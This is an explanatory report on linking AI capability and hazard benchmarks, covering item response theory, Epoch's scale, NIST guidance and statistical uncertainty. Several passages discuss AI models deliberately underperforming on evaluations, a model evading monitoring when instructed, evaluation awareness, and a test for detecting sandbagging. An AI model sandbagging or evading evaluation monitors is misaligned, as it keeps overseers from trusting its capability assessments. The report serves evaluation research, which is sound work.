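Underperformance could make a link between tests inaccurate, as an invented example shows. Researchers give two models the same laboratory-planning problems under two descriptions, one harmless and one that resembles weapons work. Model C solves 60 percent under either description, so a link based on model C treats a score under one description as equivalent to the same score under the other. Model D solves 60 percent under the harmless description but only 40 percent under the other, because its training to avoid causing harm leads it to hold back.

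The link would be wrong by 20 points for model D. This is a failure of population invariance across models, similar to a link between school tests that differs for boys and girls. The lower score would correctly describe how model D responds to direct requests, but would understate what it could do for someone who had got past its refusals.

Developers could look for this by comparing results on matched harmless and alarming versions of a task, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being caught when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. That finding doesn't show that the model tends to do so unprompted. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in a separate part of its biology assessment. Anthropic's August risk report lists, as one limitation of its case on misalignment, the possibility that evaluation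 awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Training data as a curriculum

A developer's choice of training data could also make a link between two tests inaccurate. Suppose researchers link a general biology test to a hazard suite using models trained on unfiltered data, and models that score 80 percent on the general test average 70 percent on the hazard suite.

Another developer then removes the most dangerous material from its model's training data to limit misuse. Its model still scores 80 percent on the general test but only 50 percent on the hazard suite, so the link overestimates its hazard score by 20 points. Both tests are accurate, but the relationship between their scores has changed.

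Such a filter would act much like a curriculum that leaves out algebra, though this comparison is an inference. Developers can change what each new model learns from, and far more abruptly than a state can change what its schools teach. A link between hazard tests would therefore need new checks whenever a developer made such a change, even if the tests stayed the same.

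## Attempts to put AI tests on a common scale

Researchers have built common scales for AI models, mostly from tests of general ability such as mathematics, programming and science questions. These scales include almost no hazard tests, but they show how well linking works for AI models when the scores are public.

### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Few models have taken every benchmark, and new models soon get nearly everything right on older benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. The researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, so about 80 percent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

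Their equation is:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability, and is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

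A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

In an invented example of how the joining works, benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is 0. Model P was tested only on A, model R only on B, and model Q on both.

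| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 12% (predicted) | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | 95% (predicted) | 73% | 3 |

Q's score on A puts its capability at 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Q scored 50 percent on B, so B's difficulty must also be 2. R scored 73 percent on B, which puts R's capability one unit higher, at 3. P and R are now on the same scale, even though they never took the same test.

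The comparison depends entirely on Q. Suppose Q's developer had trained it on tasks much like those in A, and without that training it would have scored only 73 percent on A. Then B's difficulty should be 1 and R's capability should be 2. Estimating B's slope also requires at least two shared models.

On the real scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units.

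### How well Epoch's scale holds up

Ho and colleagues tested the equation with tenfold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the data at a time and predicting it from the rest. The error they reported works out to about 10 percentage points for a typical score. Using a different benchmark as the fixed point made little difference. They also dropped a random set of benchmarks, 100 times over, and the estimated progress of the best models usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55.

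Another check used time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The researchers fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon in about 60 percent of the models and kept the rest to check the fit. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

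These results support using the scale to follow broad trends, but it is less reliable for predicting how a particular model will do on a particular test. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A link between the two benchmarks would therefore depend on which company's models supplied the data. Linn and Kiplinger found the same failure of population invariance with boys and girls.

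Differences among leading models are also small compared with the errors. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, a 0.2-unit difference changes the expected score by at most 5 percentage points, half the typical error. Steeper benchmarks would separate the models more.

### A second scale built from individual tasks

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected results on 11,891 separate tasks from 30 benchmarks, mostly of work that models do as agents, using software tools. They applied the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of statistical methods that estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The Rasch equation is:

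probability that a model completes a task = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

This is Epoch's equation with tasks instead of benchmarks and without the slope. For the 74 models on both scales, the rank correlation was 0.84. The correlations for programming alone and mathematics alone were almost the same. If scores on both scales follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.84 means the scales rank about 18 percent of model pairs in opposite orders.

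The agreement is encouraging, but the two scales are not fully independent, because at least six benchmarks in Messier are also on Epoch's 2025 list. The scales may therefore share some errors.

Two scoring rules can also rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. HarveyAI-Lab, a set of 1,000 legal tasks in Messier, has many separate checks for each task. Models passed every check in only 0.17 percent of attempts, but at least half the checks in 30 percent. Krsteski and colleagues found that giving partial credit instead of requiring every check hardly changed the models' order. This supports using the scores to rank models, but it doesn't help with a hazard threshold, which depends on the level a model reaches.

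### Do these scales cover hazards?

Epoch's 38 benchmarks include one security test, Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, and no test of biological weapons. Messier also includes Cybench, but only 15 of its tasks and eight combinations of model and software. A model's place on either scale therefore depends almost entirely on other skills.

The closest work on safety found no single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested as many as 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One common factor explained only 47 percent of the variation in the models' abilities. Three factors explained 77 percent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one benchmark often went with a low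 score on another.

Those benchmarks measure what a model is willing to do, whereas hazard suites are meant to measure what it could do. The study gives reason not to assume that tests with "safety" in their names all measure the same thing, but it doesn't show whether two hazard suites would fit on one scale.

### Too few models, and too closely related

Item response theory developed alongside school tests, which have thousands of test takers and comparatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. To see how much this matters, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tried four estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions, using simulated data based on six widely used benchmarks. Classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster tools could produce unreliable rankings and question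 difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), estimates of question properties in the simulations were poor with 30 models.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. It estimated question difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the work 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The estimates stayed stable, so no single model determined the results. However, this check would not reveal an error that all 12 models shared, for example because their training data were similar.

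Even a long list of models may contain little independent evidence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and warned that many were modified versions of a few base models. Treating these versions as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

The choice of models can also change what a question seems to measure. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for questions where models that were stronger overall did suspiciously worse than weaker ones. They flagged 3.8 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they used one family of models, and 28.1 percent when they used a mixture of families.

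Jo and Wilson also pointed out that two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, because some versions of IRT give more weight to questions that better separate strong models from weak ones. This may be reasonable, but it will mislead readers who think the estimate is a rescaled percentage. The Rasch model avoids the problem when all the AI models answer the same questions.

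Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined links between old and new tests. Seven models had taken both versions of METR's time-horizon test. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so simply joining the two series would distort the trend. Six models had taken both MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer test stretched the differences between models under some ways of expressing the scores but not others.

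With so few shared models, these comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more. Costa estimated that detecting a 10 percent distortion would take 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models that cover the full range of scores could reduce that number.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on analysing AI test results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) shows how to do this with data from 22 models on three benchmarks of general ability.

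The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. That full set of questions corresponds to the domain in school testing. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the test might have contained other questions.

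Keller and colleagues recommend that testers state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume. They also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates question difficulties and often gives narrower margins of error, but requires more assumptions. Developers could apply these methods to hazard suites to make each score easier to interpret, but readers still could not convert one developer's score into another's, because the two suites may sample different domains.

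### What is easier than in schools, and what is harder

The strongest way to link two tests is to give both to the same test takers, which is expensive in schools. It can be cheap with AI models, and researchers can repeat the tests as often as they like. Krsteski and colleagues ran five models on six benchmarks for about $10,000. Hazard tests that involve people or laboratory work would cost more.

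Repeating the tests removes much of the random error in a model's scores, but it cannot increase the number of models. There may be only a dozen models strong enough to help link two hazard suites, and they are not a random sample. Developers also replace them within months, often with models that score outside the range of the old data.

Linking AI tests is also difficult because a developer has to decide whether one model has crossed a threshold. Errors could cancel out in an average over many models, but such an average is of little use for this decision. The decision corresponds to reporting one child's score, the use for which the linkage committee found links weakest.

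Suppose 12 models take two hazard suites, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. A new model then takes only the first suite and gets an average score. Its predicted score on the second suite is also average, but the 95 percent interval is wide:

1. The SD of the errors around the fitted line is √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.436 SD. Correcting for the small sample raises it to 0.457.
2. The line itself is uncertain, which raises the error for a new model to 0.457 × √(1 + 1/12), or 0.476 SD.
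3. With 12 models, a 95 percent interval extends 2.23 times that amount, or 1.06 SD, in each direction.

If scores on the second suite have an average of 50 percent and an SD of 20 points, the interval runs from about 29 to 71 percent. Even with very many models, the interval would still be ±0.85 SD. A new model is more likely to be well above average, where the line is less certain. For example, the interval is about ±1.23 SD for a model 2 SD above the average on the first suite. These figures also assume that the new model resembles the other 12, which may not be true if its developer has changed the training data.

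The correlation of 0.9 is itself uncertain. With 12 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97.

### Why the strongest models agree less

A high correlation between two tests can come mostly from obvious differences between models. Old, weak models fail nearly everything and new, strong ones pass much more, so almost any two tests will rank the new models above the old ones. The tests may still rank the strongest models differently, and the order of those models is what matters for hazard thresholds.

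In the example, scores on the first suite explain 81 percent of the variation on the second (0.9²), leaving 19 percent unexplained. If the strongest models are spread only a third as widely on the first suite as the whole group, and the errors stay the same size, the explained part falls to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09, while the unexplained part stays at 0.19. The correlation among the strongest models is then √(0.09 ÷ 0.28), or about 0.57. If scores follow bell curves, 31 percent of pairs of these models would be ordered differently by the two suites, compared with 14 percent of pairs across the full range.

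Real benchmarks have a similar problem. *Model or Scaffold?* describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found that statistical tests could no longer rank the top entries on SWE-bench Verified, even when comparing results on the same tasks. They also found that changing the scaffold, the software through which a model acts, could move a model's score by up to 30 percentage points. On the joint scale in *DualEval* (2026), the ranks of models near the middle were uncertain by four to six places in most subjects.

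### Giving every model the same test

If a new model can be tested on both suites, no link between them is needed. One developer could run the other's suite on its model. The main obstacle is secrecy, since a developer that shares its hazard questions risks leaking them into training data or to someone who wants to cause harm. An outside body that both developers trust could hold the questions and test all the models.

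US and British government bodies have taken steps towards a common scale, though not yet with a shared hazard suite. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests developers' models on data the developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute datasets, which could in principle include hazard tests. Costa describes an evaluation by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used the same scaffolds, controlled computing budgets and tasks kept secret from developers. In Britain, two researchers from the government's AI Security Institute helped write the study of eight safety benchmarks, which gave the same questions to models from many developers.

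A common test removes the need for a conversion table and prevents developers from choosing the tasks that suit them. But identical conditions may not bring out every model's best performance. Costa notes that a fixed computing budget can understate what some models can do, or change how models rank. The tester also needs versions of the models without safeguards, which developers may not want to provide. And if everyone relies on one test, any gap in its content affects every result, and developers have a reason to train their models to do badly on it.

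An outside tester could check for some kinds of deliberate underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on some questions in a safety benchmark, then looked for unlikely patterns, such as passing hard questions but failing easy ones. They caught at least 80 percent of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. This method can miss a model that underperforms evenly on all questions, unless the tester has earlier results for comparison. The models in the study were following simple instructions, and a model trying to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

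### Reporting more about each test

Developers could instead keep their own suites but describe them fully. NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for this, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and argues for publishing results on every question, so that outsiders can look for faulty questions and check what a benchmark measures.

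Full reporting takes little effort and doesn't require rival developers to cooperate. Readers could see whether one developer allowed five attempts and another only one, and they could rescore the results under a common rule. But full reporting can't supply results that nobody collected. If only one suite tests laboratory troubleshooting, even a full report won't show how the other developer's model would have done at it.

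Developers also have more reason to keep questions secret in hazard suites than in ordinary benchmarks. A developer could publish which numbered questions each model got right without publishing the questions. Outsiders could then check the margins of error but not judge the content, and differences in content were the main reason school tests were hard to link.

### Asking experts whether thresholds match

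A third possibility is to ask experts whether two developers' thresholds describe the same danger. This is a form of social moderation, as when judges matched Iowa test scores to NAEP's levels. Experts can consider evidence beyond test scores, such as trials with people and the strength of a model's safeguards. They can also make the comparison now, using the test suites developers already have.

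The school evidence gives reasons for caution about expert judgment. Iowa's judges set lower minimum scores than the statistical link produced, and NAEP's judges set very different ones depending on the procedure. Experts may also misjudge what is hard for a model. NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

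Defining levels by how many people could do a task could make such judgments more exact. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose scales on which the number of people who would succeed falls by a fixed factor with each level. If the factor is ten, one person in 100 can do a task at level 2 and one in 1,000 a task at level 3. This would give words like "novice" and "expert" a common meaning. But the researchers used data from school and cognitive tests, including TIMSS, and relied on a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would do. No comparable data exist on how many people could carry out each step of making a biological weapon.

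Expert judgment would be easier to check if both developers had also run a common test on their models. Experts who considered two thresholds equivalent could then see whether models each developer placed just above its own threshold got similar scores on it.
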